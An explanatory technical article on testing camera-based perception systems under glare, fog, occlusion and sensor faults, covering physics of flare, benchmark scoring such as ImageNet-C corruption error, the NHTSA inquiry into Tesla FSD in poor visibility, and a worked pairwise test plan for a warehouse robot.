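# Testing machine perception with deliberate glare, occlusion and reflections

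## What a degradation test is and how such tests differ

Degradation testing measures how well a machine-perception system works when its view gets worse. Such systems learn their task from example images. They include detectors that find pedestrians for a car and models that use camera images to move a robot arm. A degradation is a change in viewing conditions that weakens or confuses the visual evidence without changing the correct answer, such as glare across a road sign or a shop window that reflects the street. The tester runs the system on the degraded view and on a clean baseline, which is the same task and scene without the degradation. This paired comparison keeps the tester from blaming the degradation for errors caused by a hard scene.

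Ordinary test sets contain few images with glare, occlusion or reflections, so a system can score well on them and still fail in bad light. Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* that the networks of that time often lost as much as 30 to 40% of their accuracy between clean and naturally degraded images.

### From the sun to the brakes

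A car is driving west on a clear evening when a pedestrian steps off the kerb with the sun low behind her. The side of her facing the car is in shadow, right beside the brightest thing in the scene. If a parked van also hides her legs, no light from them enters the camera, and no processing of that frame can recover them.

The rest of the light passes through the lens, which always sends some of it to the wrong place. Dust, scratches and the edge of the aperture scatter some sunlight over the image, and some bounces between the glass surfaces. *Toward Flare-Free Images*, a survey of lens flare by Kotp and Torki (2023), attributes streaks and haze to the scattering and strings of ghostly polygons to the internal reflections. Liu, Shah and Wandell (2024), in *ISETHDR*, a physics-based simulation of cameras in driving scenes, put the stray light from any one pair of reflecting surfaces at typically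 less than a ten-thousandth of the source. The sun is so bright that even a ten-thousandth of its light is a lot to add to the image of a coat in shadow.

Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, model glare as a convolution:

l_s(x, y) = l_in(x, y) ⊛ g(x, y)

Here l_in is the light a perfect lens would deliver, l_s is the light that reaches the sensor, and g describes how a single bright point smears over the rest of the picture. If g is known, software can approximately reverse the smearing.

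Noise limits how well software can remove flare. Photons arrive at random, and a count of N photons varies by about √N. Suppose a pedestrian's coat sends 200 photons to one pixel and the road behind her sends 100 to another. The difference of 100 is much larger than the noise of 10 to 14. If flare adds 10,000 photons to both pixels, software can subtract the 10,000, but it can't subtract the noise, which has grown to about 100, as large as the difference. Averaging neighbouring pixels may still reveal a large shape, but it loses fine detail.

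Information can be lost completely at the sensor. A pixel has a maximum reading, and all brightnesses above it look the same, which engineers call saturation. *Emergent Visual Sensors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reports that the leading automotive sensors of its time had a dynamic range of 120 decibels, or about a million to one between the brightest and darkest light they could record together. Reflections off car bodies and wet-looking roads could still exceed what those cameras could handle. Calculations to reverse glare fail inside a saturated patch because they need the true brightness of the source. Alam and colleagues estimate that brightness, which may help correct the surrounding pixels but does not show what lay inside the patch.

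Changing the exposure changes which parts of an image lose detail. *Soft Prototyping Camera Designs for Car Detection* (2019) points out that an exposure short enough to save a bright sky makes cars in shadow harder to see. Liu and colleagues photographed a cyclist on a road at night and simulated a separate night scene with a motorcyclist. Both riders became more visible as the exposure rose from 5 milliseconds towards 40, but at the longest setting flare from the headlights behind them hid a large part of each. The loss has to be prevented during capture. The same researchers simulated a sensor with a second light detector in every pixel, a hundred times less sensitive than the main one, and it preserved contrast in parts of the image where the main detector had saturated.

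Next, the image signal processor (ISP), the camera stage that turns raw sensor readings into a finished image, fills in colour, corrects the white balance, compresses the brightness range and removes noise. Some of these steps permanently discard information. Aggressive denoising can erase the fine texture that identifies a person, according to *Restore What Matters* (2026), a paper on face, body and gait recognition. Testers can rerun the ISP with gentler settings only if they have kept the raw readings.

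*A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts degradations by whether they arise in the environment, in the sensor and optics, in the image signal processor (ISP) or compression, or in the wider system, including data transfer from camera to computer. This is useful because degradations with different causes can look alike. Poor focus, motion during the exposure and smoothing by the ISP all produce blur, but a detector that tolerates one kind may fail on another.

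A theorem from information theory sets the limit on all later repair. Write y for the fact of interest (is there a pedestrian?), x for the recorded image and z for any processed version of x. The data processing inequality states that

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Processing an image cannot add information about the scene. It can still help a real classifier. For a simplified problem with two classes, Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, proved that for any finite number of training examples some preprocessing step improves accuracy, even though the classifier approaches the best possible one as examples accumulate. Their step strips away variation that has no bearing on the class, which leaves the classifier less to learn. With a detector already trained on clean pictures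 the benefit is easier to explain, since de-glaring makes the new image resemble the training images.

Software can recover a pedestrian's outline if it is still faintly present in the pixel values, but not if the pedestrian is inside a saturated patch. A restoration network may generate a convincing figure there, but the figure comes from its training data. Any new evidence of the pedestrian has to come from another frame or sensor.

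The detector then turns the frame into boxes with confidence scores, and the software drops every box that scores below a threshold. Glare can push the woman's score below that threshold even when a human passenger can see her clearly. In that case, the frame still contains enough information to detect her, and the model is at fault. Retraining may fix this, and so may a lower threshold if more false alarms are acceptable.

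The machine is the last stage. A single missed frame may do no harm if the tracking software carries the pedestrian over from the frame before. If the system misses her for a full second at 50 km/h, the car travels 14 metres in that time, and no later stage can recover that distance. The car's response also changes the next image, because a small swerve may move the sun behind a building or directly behind her head.

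### Natural degradations and adversarial attacks

A natural degradation arises from the surroundings, the camera or the image processing, and does not depend on the model under test. In the 2021 review, Drenkow and colleagues define natural corruptions as low-probability draws from the same process that produces normal images: unusual weather, lighting, sensor states or processing. Independence from the model matters more than rarity, since a commuter who drives west may meet a low sun every clear evening.

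An adversarial attack depends on the model entirely. In the standard formulation, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes, the attacker looks for the small change δ that does the most damage:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where f is the model, x the image, y the correct label, L a measure of error and ε a cap on the size of the change. Sun glare does not fit this formula. It alters large areas by large amounts, far beyond any cap meant to keep δ imperceptible, and hardly any δ within the cap is a pattern that a lens could produce. Nor does resistance to one kind of input establish resistance to the other. The 2021 review cites results that cast doubt on how closely the two go together.

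Degradation tests and adversarial attacks can both use software or physical objects. An attacker can print an optimised patch and stick it on a wall, and a tester can simulate ordinary fog in software. A test is harder to classify when the tester searches hundreds of sun positions for the one that causes the most misses. A driver might meet any of these conditions, so the inputs are natural, but the selection is adversarial. The proportion of failures in such a search does not show how often the system fails on the road.

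### Two choices that define a test

One difference between degradation tests is how they produce the degradation. In a computed corruption, software alters an image or sensor stream after the sensor has recorded it. In recapture, the tester photographs a printed or displayed image again under controlled light and camera settings. In a staged degradation, lamps, glass, mirrors, dirt or obstacles physically change the scene before the camera records it.

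Tests also differ in what runs during them. In an offline test, a model processes recorded data, and its output does not affect what it receives next. A hardware-in-the-loop (HiL) test runs the deployed computer or sensor while a replay or simulation supplies some or all of its surroundings. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it observes next. If the system is a real moving vehicle, engineers call the test vehicle-in-the-loop (ViL). The categories can overlap, since a HiL test is also closed-loop if the simulator responds to the deployed computer's commands.

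The two choices are independent. The low sun could appear in any of these tests:

| | Model offline | Deployed hardware, no feedback | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computed** | Add glare to stored street images and run the detector | Replay a recorded drive on the car's computer and add glare as the frames arrive | Add glare to the live camera stream of a moving car |
| **Recaptured** | Photograph a print of the street with a lamp in view, then run the detector on the new photographs | Point the car's own camera at a screen that replays the drive, with a lamp beside it | Film a simulator's screen with the car's camera and let the steering commands move the simulated car |
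| **Staged** | Photograph a dummy with and without a lamp behind it and analyse the pictures later | Set a lamp before the car's camera on a bench and replay the data of the other sensors | Drive towards the dummy and the lamp on a test track |

Tests on real cars and tests on stored images can each use either real or artificial glare. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a full-size Volkswagen along a public street while software corrupted the camera and laser-scanner data before it reached the driving program. Alam and colleagues took camera frames of a tunnel scene with physical glare, then ran programs on them for tasks such as object detection and depth estimation. Their reference answers came from running the same programs on images of the scene under uniform light. This isolates the effect of glare, but it counts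 a mistake as correct if the program makes it under both lighting conditions.

How much of the imaging chain a test covers depends on how the tester makes the degradation. Adding glare to a stored picture leaves its exposure unchanged, whereas a real lamp in view can make the camera darken the whole frame. Liu and colleagues also object to pasting flare onto finished pictures because these no longer record the light source's true brightness, so the added flare may be too weak or too strong. Staging the glare with a real lamp avoids both problems, but the test cannot be repeated exactly because lamps drift and people move.

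### What a result can support

"Detector A handles glare better than detector B" is a claim about ranking, the most modest claim that testers make. Both detectors can be tested on the same images, and their scores may all be too high or too low as long as the order holds in real use. That depends on the test's predictive validity, meaning how well its results forecast results under the conditions that matter. A ranking also depends on the mix of conditions and how they are weighted, since A may be better in fog and B in glare. ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark of computed corruptions, gives every corruption type and strength equal weight in its summary score. Drenkow and colleagues object in the 2021 review that natural conditions differ widely in frequency and consequence.

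A failure rate in use demands much more. It requires the failure rate under each condition c and also the frequency of that condition:

P(failure) = Σ p(c) · P(failure | c)

Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians in strong glare and 1% otherwise, and that 2% of encounters on the road involve strong glare. Its overall miss rate on the road is 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 1.8%. A degradation test with glare in half its trials would give 20.5%, which overstates the road miss rate. Correcting for this requires knowing how often strong glare occurs on the road, which the test doesn't measure. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* notes that such frequencies may come from expert knowledge or real-world data.

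One reproducible case is enough to show that a failure exists, provided the conditions could really occur. The Stanford page calls the search for such cases falsification. In an early example, *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018) tested several person detectors on images with computed corruptions, using depth from stereo cameras to make haze and defocus more realistic. It found catastrophic drops in performance after barely perceptible changes. A 2018 blog post of the same title reproduces the worst images, in which keeping the person detected under moderate blur or haze meant accepting 1,000 to 100,000 times as many false alarms per image. These images prove that the weakness existed, but because they are the worst cases, they don't show how common it was. A search that finds no failures also proves little about safety.

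Explaining a failure is a separate task again, and Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook on testing autonomous systems, also treat it apart from finding failures and estimating their probability. A drop in detections when the sun is in view does not reveal which stage of the chain caused it. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, propose measuring the average causal effect of each imaging factor V:

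ACE = E[M | do(V = v′)] − E[M | do(V = v)]

M is a performance measure such as accuracy, and "do" means setting the factor to a value rather than waiting for that value to occur. The method can estimate this from ordinary recordings, but only if the tester has written down beforehand how the factors influence one another and has measured the ones that matter.

In a bench test with a lamp, the tester can control flare and automatic darkening separately. Locking the exposure while the lamp is on removes the darkening and leaves the flare. Covering the lamp while keeping the short exposure removes the flare and leaves the darkening. If the system misses the pedestrian only in the second arrangement, the exposure control needs fixing, and a cleaner lens or a glare-removal program would not solve the problem.

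## Choosing which degradations to test and how strong to make them

Testers can't try every way in which a camera's view might get worse, so they have to choose. The choice starts with the conditions the system must handle, which engineers call its operational design domain. For a delivery robot, these include the streets on its route, the hours it runs and the weather it goes out in. A tester who walks the route at several times of day will notice things that are easy to miss from a desk, such as an office front that reflects the afternoon sun across a crossing.

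### Checking the list against known sensor faults

Lists of degradations that start from the surroundings tend to consist mostly of weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bias in research, where public datasets of bad driving conditions mostly cover weather and neglect broken hardware, poor calibration, faulty software and combinations of these. The paper's catalogue covers cameras, radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, and groups faults by root cause.

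Hardware faults include dead pixels and damaged lenses. Environmental faults, such as glare and fog, come from outside the sensor. Calibration faults are errors or drift in the values that describe the sensor, such as the direction a camera points. Software faults include mistakes in the image signal processor. The last category, synergistic faults, covers causes that act together. For example, a scratched lens may do little harm on a dull day but spread light over half the picture when the sun is low.

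The catalogue records each fault's mechanism, its visible symptom and the part of the sensor affected. A tester can use it to check whether each fault could happen to their system. Possenti and colleagues also released a toolkit of 94 routines that add such faults to recorded data (41 for cameras, 27 for LiDAR and 26 for radar). Each routine has four severity levels and labels every frame with the fault and its strength. It can also apply a fault in a burst, an unbroken run of bad frames, which can show how long tracking software keeps tracking an object that is no longer visible to the camera.

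The routines copy a fault's effect on the finished data and do not simulate the sensor. The paper illustrates its faults on driving recordings but does not measure how much each one harms a detector. It is therefore a good source of faults to test but offers little help in ranking them.

### Triggering conditions

The road-safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as built but are still not good enough for the situation, a field engineers call the safety of the intended functionality. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under the first standard and environmental interference under the second.

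The central idea in ISO 21448 is the triggering condition, a specific condition in a driving scenario that makes the system react in a way that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Low sun becomes a triggering condition only when it exposes a weakness, such as a detector trained on very few backlit pedestrians, and the car fails to brake as a result. The same sun may cause no problem for a car whose radar also detects the pedestrian. Testers can therefore borrow ideas from another system's list but shouldn't copy it whole. It helps if each entry states the condition, the weakness it is suspected to expose, and the dangerous action that would follow. If nobody can supply all three, the entry can probably wait.

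The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. This matters for driver assistance, where the driver has to take over when the cameras fail but may not know that they have failed.

### What the Tesla investigation adds

Crash records show the conditions in which a system in use has already failed. Since October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in poor visibility. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires the driver's supervision. When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

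NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD began with four crash reports. By 18 March 2026, when the agency closed its preliminary evaluation with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne obscurants like fog and dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

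Tesla began work on an update to the warning software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Tesla also said limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

The agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on the same day in March. The opening document, issued under the same title, covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and adds six recent incidents that may be related. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It wanted the answers tied to measurable quantities such as visibility range. It also asked how long FSD takes to recognise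 a degraded view and then to alert the driver, and why a 2024 change turned one warning from red to yellow and removed its chime.

NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the letter's 24 questions. The answer to the question about detection distances was still due on 12 August. No recall or closing decision appears to have followed by early December 2026, so the findings are those of an open investigation.

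The nine crashes are reason enough to test glare, fog and dust on any vehicle that depends on cameras. They don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published how many miles FSD drove into glare or fog, and some crashes are probably missing from the count. They also show that a test should score both whether the system detects the object and whether it detects that its view is poor early enough to respond. The clean baseline matters for the second score too, because a system that warns constantly will never miss a degraded view, but its drivers will learn to ignore the warnings.

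In the July letter, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear. It notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain, headlights may overcome darkness, and exposure compensation may deal with light shining into the camera. A rain test should therefore run with the wipers on, or it will exaggerate the effect of rain.

Consumer ratings only partly fill this gap. The pedestrian-braking protocols that Euro NCAP, the European car-rating programme, used until 2025 included night-time runs but required dry weather and at least a kilometre of visibility. Testers also had to avoid driving towards or away from direct sun, so a good rating under those rules is not evidence of how a car performs in glare or fog. Euro NCAP introduced revised protocols for 2026, and a tester who wants to borrow its conditions should use the current edition.

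### Stating severity in physical units

Many benchmarks grade a degradation from 1 to 5, which is convenient for comparing models on the same images. But an observer can't identify level 3 fog outdoors, and two programs may render it differently. A visibility of 50 metres means the same thing to a tester, a meteorologist and a safety manager. Weather records can also show how many hours a year visibility falls that low at a given site, and a tester needs that frequency to turn test results into an estimated failure rate.

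Each kind of degradation has a natural measure. Fog is measured by visibility in metres, rain in millimetres per hour, and light in lux, the amount falling on a surface. A bright office has about 500 lux and direct midday sun about 100,000. Occlusion is measured by how much of the target is hidden and which part, since a detector may still detect a person whose legs are hidden but miss one whose head is hidden.

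In *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026) present a test framework built around such units. SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) is the task of working out where a moving camera is while building a map of its surroundings. The framework takes clean recordings and adds fog set by visibility, rain set by intensity, and motion blur set by the camera's speed and exposure time. Starting from clean recordings lets a tester change one thing at a time. A sequence recorded in real fog has whatever visibility there was that day, and it may also be darker than the clear sequence it is compared with.

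Fog shows why some effects need scene depth, meaning the distance from the camera to each point in the picture. The framework uses a standard description of fog, the Koschmieder model, which can be written as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

J is the colour a point would have in clear air, A is the colour of the fog, d is the distance to the point, and t is the fraction of the point's light that gets through. β is the thickness of the fog. By a common convention, visibility V is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, so β is about 3/V.

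In fog with a visibility of 50 metres, a pedestrian keeps about 55% of her contrast at 10 metres, 22% at 25 metres and 5% at 50 metres. Software that spreads an even grey veil over the picture reduces contrast equally at all distances, which makes near objects too faint or far ones too clear. A detector's score on such images therefore doesn't correspond to its performance in any particular real fog.

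Many recordings lack depth data, so Hefny and colleagues compute depth from the two views of a stereo camera or estimate it from a single picture with a neural network. Errors in depth make the simulated fog too thin or too thick. For example, if the network places a truck at 40 metres when it is at 50, the truck keeps 9% of its contrast instead of 5%.

The framework also searches for the severity at which a system fails. The tester first defines failure, for example as a path whose average distance from the true one, by a standard measure, exceeds 1.5 metres. In an example from the paper, the search starts with fog at visibilities of 10 and 20 metres. The system fails at 10 and passes at 20, so the search tries 15 and then 12, and the system passes both. These four runs place the boundary between 10 and 12 metres.

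Such a search can find points where a small change in conditions causes a large jump in error, which a few fixed levels would miss. Hefny and colleagues tested seven SLAM programs on three datasets. For one widely used program, ORB-SLAM3, in simulated fog at night, a change of 3 metres in visibility raised the error about 93-fold. In another test, the image features that such programs follow from frame to frame remained stable in rain of 50 millimetres per hour but failed completely at 200. Night and fog together degraded performance much more than either alone.

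The halving method assumes that a system which fails at one severity also fails at every higher one. That is reasonable for fog but less safe for glare, where moving the sun a few degrees can shift a ghost image off the pedestrian and make a brighter scene easier. Results near the boundary may also vary from run to run, so a single pass there is weak evidence. A tester can guard against both problems by repeating the runs near the boundary and trying a few severities well beyond it.

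### Tying severity to the task

A physical unit describes the condition, but it doesn't say how much degradation is too much. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, took the answer from the braking distance. Their work at NIST, the US standards institute, simulated a car that approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The distance it needs to stop is

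sd = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f)

where s is the speed in kilometres per hour, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance covered before braking starts and the second is the braking itself. The tests used a stopping distance of 25.55 metres, for a dry road.

The researchers ran five object detectors on every frame and averaged their probabilities for a stop sign, counting any below 0.20 as zero. To pass, the average had to reach 0.75 before the car came within the stopping distance, and stay there. If one detector missed the sign completely, the other four had to average 0.94.

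The first round was meant to find out which factors mattered most. It varied cloud, rain, fog, and the sun's height and compass direction, each at three levels, which gave 243 combinations. Four degrees of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to a badly obscured one, brought the total to 972 scenarios. A second round of 1,056 scenarios explored the most important factors more finely and added obstacles such as bushes, poles and graffiti. Many scenarios caused no trouble. Poor light, whether from fog or a low sun, did the most harm. Obstacles delayed recognition of the sign and worsened the effects of bad weather. A few drives with a real car showed similar losses, though Vassilev and colleagues describe this as qualitative support.

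Screening with a coarse grid and then refining it is sound, and so is the link to stopping distance. The severities are harder to use, because fog of 66.67% is a simulator setting that nobody can compare with a weather report. The paper also uses the dry-road stopping distance when the simulated weather is wet. By its formula, a car would need about 50.7 metres to stop on a wet road with a friction of 0.25, so a car that recognises the sign at 30 metres in the rain passes the test but might run past the sign on a real road.

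The study also uses the spread between the five detectors as an indication of trouble, but agreement can mislead. If all five miss the sign, the spread is zero, and they may well miss the same things because they learned from the same set of images.

### A worked example: a robot near a sunlit door

Suppose a warehouse robot relies on a camera to detect people, and its route passes a loading door that faces west. It travels at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 1 metre before braking and 2 metres while braking, so it must detect a person from at least 3 metres away and keep detecting them as it approaches.

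Most of the degradations on the list come from conditions at the site. Late sun shines through the door behind anyone standing there, the floor is shiny in places and wet in others, pallets hide people's legs, and mist drifts in on winter mornings. From the fault catalogue, the tester adds dust on the lens and slow exposure control, which may leave the picture white for a moment when the robot turns out of a dark aisle. The catalogue also lists dead pixels and a camera knocked out of line, but the tester leaves these two out because a routine check against a printed target would find them without anyone standing in the robot's path.

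The levels below are illustrative. On a real site, the strongest level should come from light-meter readings taken at camera height on the worst days.

| Degradation | Unit | Baseline | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun through the door | Lux at the lens | 300 (door shut) | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Person behind a pallet | Share of body hidden, seen from 3 m | 0% | 30% | 60% |
| Shiny or wet floor | Gloss units, from a gloss meter | 10 | 40 | 80 |
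| Dust on the lens | Share of lens covered | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Mist | Visibility | Clear | 30 m | 10 m |
| Turn towards the door | Time since the turn | 5 s | 1 s | 0.2 s |

The units already help to set priorities. Mist that cuts visibility to 30 metres would be a serious problem for a car, but a person seen from 3 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast, so mist probably matters less here than sun.

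Six degradations at three levels make 729 combinations. Most failures that involve a combination will, one hopes, need only two things to go wrong together, such as strong sun and a dusty lens. A tester can cover every such pair with far fewer trials, a method known as pairwise testing. For the first four degradations, nine setups are enough:

| Setup | Sun (lux) | Body hidden | Floor gloss | Lens dust |
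|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0% | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | 300 | 30% | 40 | 5% |
| 3 | 300 | 60% | 80 | 20% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0% | 40 | 20% |
| 5 | 3,000 | 30% | 80 | 0% |
| 6 | 3,000 | 60% | 10 | 5% |
| 7 | 30,000 | 0% | 80 | 5% |
| 8 | 30,000 | 30% | 10 | 20% |
| 9 | 30,000 | 60% | 40 | 0% |

For any two columns, every pairing of their levels appears exactly once. Setup 1 is the clean baseline. Setup 8 combines strong sun with a very dusty lens. If the robot fails there, the tester can clean the lens and repeat the test to see whether the dust caused the failure.

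The nine setups miss most combinations of three or more degradations, including the worst case, in which all four are strong. That case is worth adding by hand, as are four setups with a single strong degradation each, because without them it is hard to tell what any one factor does alone. Mist needs a trial by itself and another in strong sun, since droplets scatter sunlight. The quick turn only makes sense with the door open, so it gets one trial in strong sun. This makes 17 setups, and in each the tester records whether the robot detected the person by 3 metres and whether it reported a poor view.

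If sunlight turns out to be the main problem, the remaining tests should look for the light level at which the robot starts to fail. For example, if it passes at 3,000 lux and fails at 30,000, the next trial should be near 10,000, because stepping by equal ratios of light is more useful than stepping by equal differences. A few more trials, each halving the remaining range on this ratio scale, will give a figure that the warehouse can compare with its own light meter readings when deciding what time to close the door.

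## Corruption benchmarks and how well they predict real conditions

The easiest way to test degradation is to corrupt existing labelled images in software and count the extra mistakes a model makes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) gave this method its standard form. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, starts from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as toucan and pelican. Software applies 15 corruptions to every image at five severities, which produces 75 degraded copies of the whole set with the original labels.

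| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Some of these corruptions imitate a physical cause. Shot noise copies the random arrival of photons, and zoom blur copies the effect of a camera moving quickly towards an object. The software also varies each corruption from image to image, so no two fog clouds are the same. The list includes no glare or reflections, and only snow and frost block the view.

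Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test how well models perform in conditions that were not in their training data, so they asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to disclose it if they did.

### Corruption error

Let E(s, c) be the share of images that a model gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error compares the model's mistakes with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick:

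CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The division keeps harder corruptions from dominating the average. Fog, for example, usually hides an object more than brightening does. The benchmark's main score is the mean of the 15 corruption errors (mCE), and lower is better.

A model can earn a good mCE just by being accurate on clean images. Relative corruption error counts only the mistakes that the corruption adds:

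Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E_clean] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s, c) − E_AlexNet,clean]

Here is an example with invented error rates for fog, in per cent:

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 60 | 68 | 75 | 82 | 90 | 375 |
| New model | 24 | 35 | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 275 |

The new model's corruption error is 275/375, or 73%, but its relative corruption error is (275 − 120)/(375 − 220), or exactly 100%. Fog adds as many mistakes to the new model as to AlexNet, so its lower corruption error comes entirely from better performance on clean images. A reader could also interpret the printed formula as subtracting the clean error once instead of at every severity, which would give 76%. Anyone who reports relative corruption error should therefore state how they calculated it.

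ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on clean images, against AlexNet's 43.5%, and a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7%. It made 57% as many mistakes as AlexNet on brightened images, about the same ratio as on clean ones. On images seen through simulated frosted glass it made 89% as many, losing most of its advantage. Measured by relative corruption error, ResNet-50 was about as robust as AlexNet.

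Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers have used slightly different pipelines for ImageNet-C, and it takes its AlexNet figures and data preparation from an earlier study.

### The same format in driving tests

Researchers have since applied the format to many other tasks, and lately to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) made the broadest comparison for driver assistance in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*. They found 38 types of corruption in the literature and kept 32, dropping those that could change the correct answer or produce an impossible scene. For example, they dropped rotation because it can turn the road upside down.

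The researchers set the severities by strengthening each corruption until they could no longer understand the scene. They used the step just before that as the maximum and divided the range below it into five equal steps. This keeps the images readable to people, but it ties the levels to the judgement of a few researchers.

The researchers tested two systems, SegFormer and DAVE-2. SegFormer labels every pixel of an image as road, vehicle and so on, and it ran offline on computer-rendered street scenes. Its score is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover together. DAVE-2 turns camera frames into steering and throttle commands. It drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, while software corrupted every frame. Because this was a closed-loop test, the software had to keep up with the simulator.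 The researchers left out zoom blur because it took 96 milliseconds a frame and only 33 were available.

The table gives averages over the five severities for some of the corruptions.

| Corruption | Segmentation IoU | Runs completed, Udacity | Runs completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
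| Poisson (shot) noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |

Synthetic snow barely affected segmentation, but DAVE-2 left the road in 35 of 50 runs with snow in the Udacity simulator. Impulse noise was among the worst corruptions for segmentation but did almost no harm to driving. The effects of snow and contrast also differed between the two simulators. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 separately in each simulator, so the difference could come from the simulators or from the trained networks. Testers can't assume that a corruption that is harmless for one task or model will be harmless for another, and results on a real road may differ again.

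The researchers then trained both systems further on corrupted images. Segmentation IoU rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain, and DAVE-2 completed 57% of foggy runs, up from 14%. A graphics engine had rendered this weather, so the result shows transfer from one kind of artificial degradation to another. Some of the gain may come from street scenes and roads in the extra training that were new to the models, since segmentation in clear weather also improved, from 0.663 to 0.718. Training a copy of each model on the same scenes without corruptions would show how much.

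### Corrupting several sensors

Many vehicles combine cameras with radar and LiDAR, and a test that corrupts only the camera images doesn't show what happens when the other sensors fail too. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present Occluded nuScenes, a degraded version of a public driving dataset recorded with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. They added dirt, water blur, scratches and a hazy film to the camera images. Their scripts can also switch off one radar, shift radar points at random, delete a chosen share of radar or LiDAR points, or blank out part of the LiDAR's view.

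The dirt corruption adds three layers of patches to each image:

I′ = min(max(I + α(M₀ + M₁ + M₂), 0), 255)

I is the original pixel value, the Ms are the layers, and α is an opacity between 0.1 and 0.3. The minimum and maximum keep the result between 0 and 255, the range of pixel values in a finished image.

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of these settings with structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical images. At opacities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, dirt lowered the score by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88, and water blur lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45. Dirt therefore degrades the image much more than water blur at the same opacity, and the first two levels of water blur are almost equally severe.

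All three models did worse on the occluded data. A vehicle segmentation model fell from 47.4 to 34.3, a map segmentation model from 70.9 to 60.1 and a 3D object detector from 56.6 to 48.6. The models perform different tasks and are scored differently, so these figures can't be used to rank them. Kumar and colleagues give one combined result for each model, so the figures also don't show which occlusion caused the drops.

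The dataset keeps all the original labels, even for objects behind opaque dirt. That suits a safety assessment, because a car must avoid pedestrians even when its lens is dirty. A comparison of detectors would be better if it scored completely hidden objects separately, because no detector can find them from that image alone.

The LiDAR script for fog and heavy rain deletes points with the same probability at every distance. Real fog weakens distant returns more than near ones, so the script probably leaves too many distant points and too few close ones. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their occlusions only approximate real sensor degradation.

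### When the same name means different things

Two programs can offer a corruption with the same name and produce quite different images. Becker and colleagues, whose taxonomy sorts degradations by their cause in the imaging chain, measured the strength of the corruptions in three software packages. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

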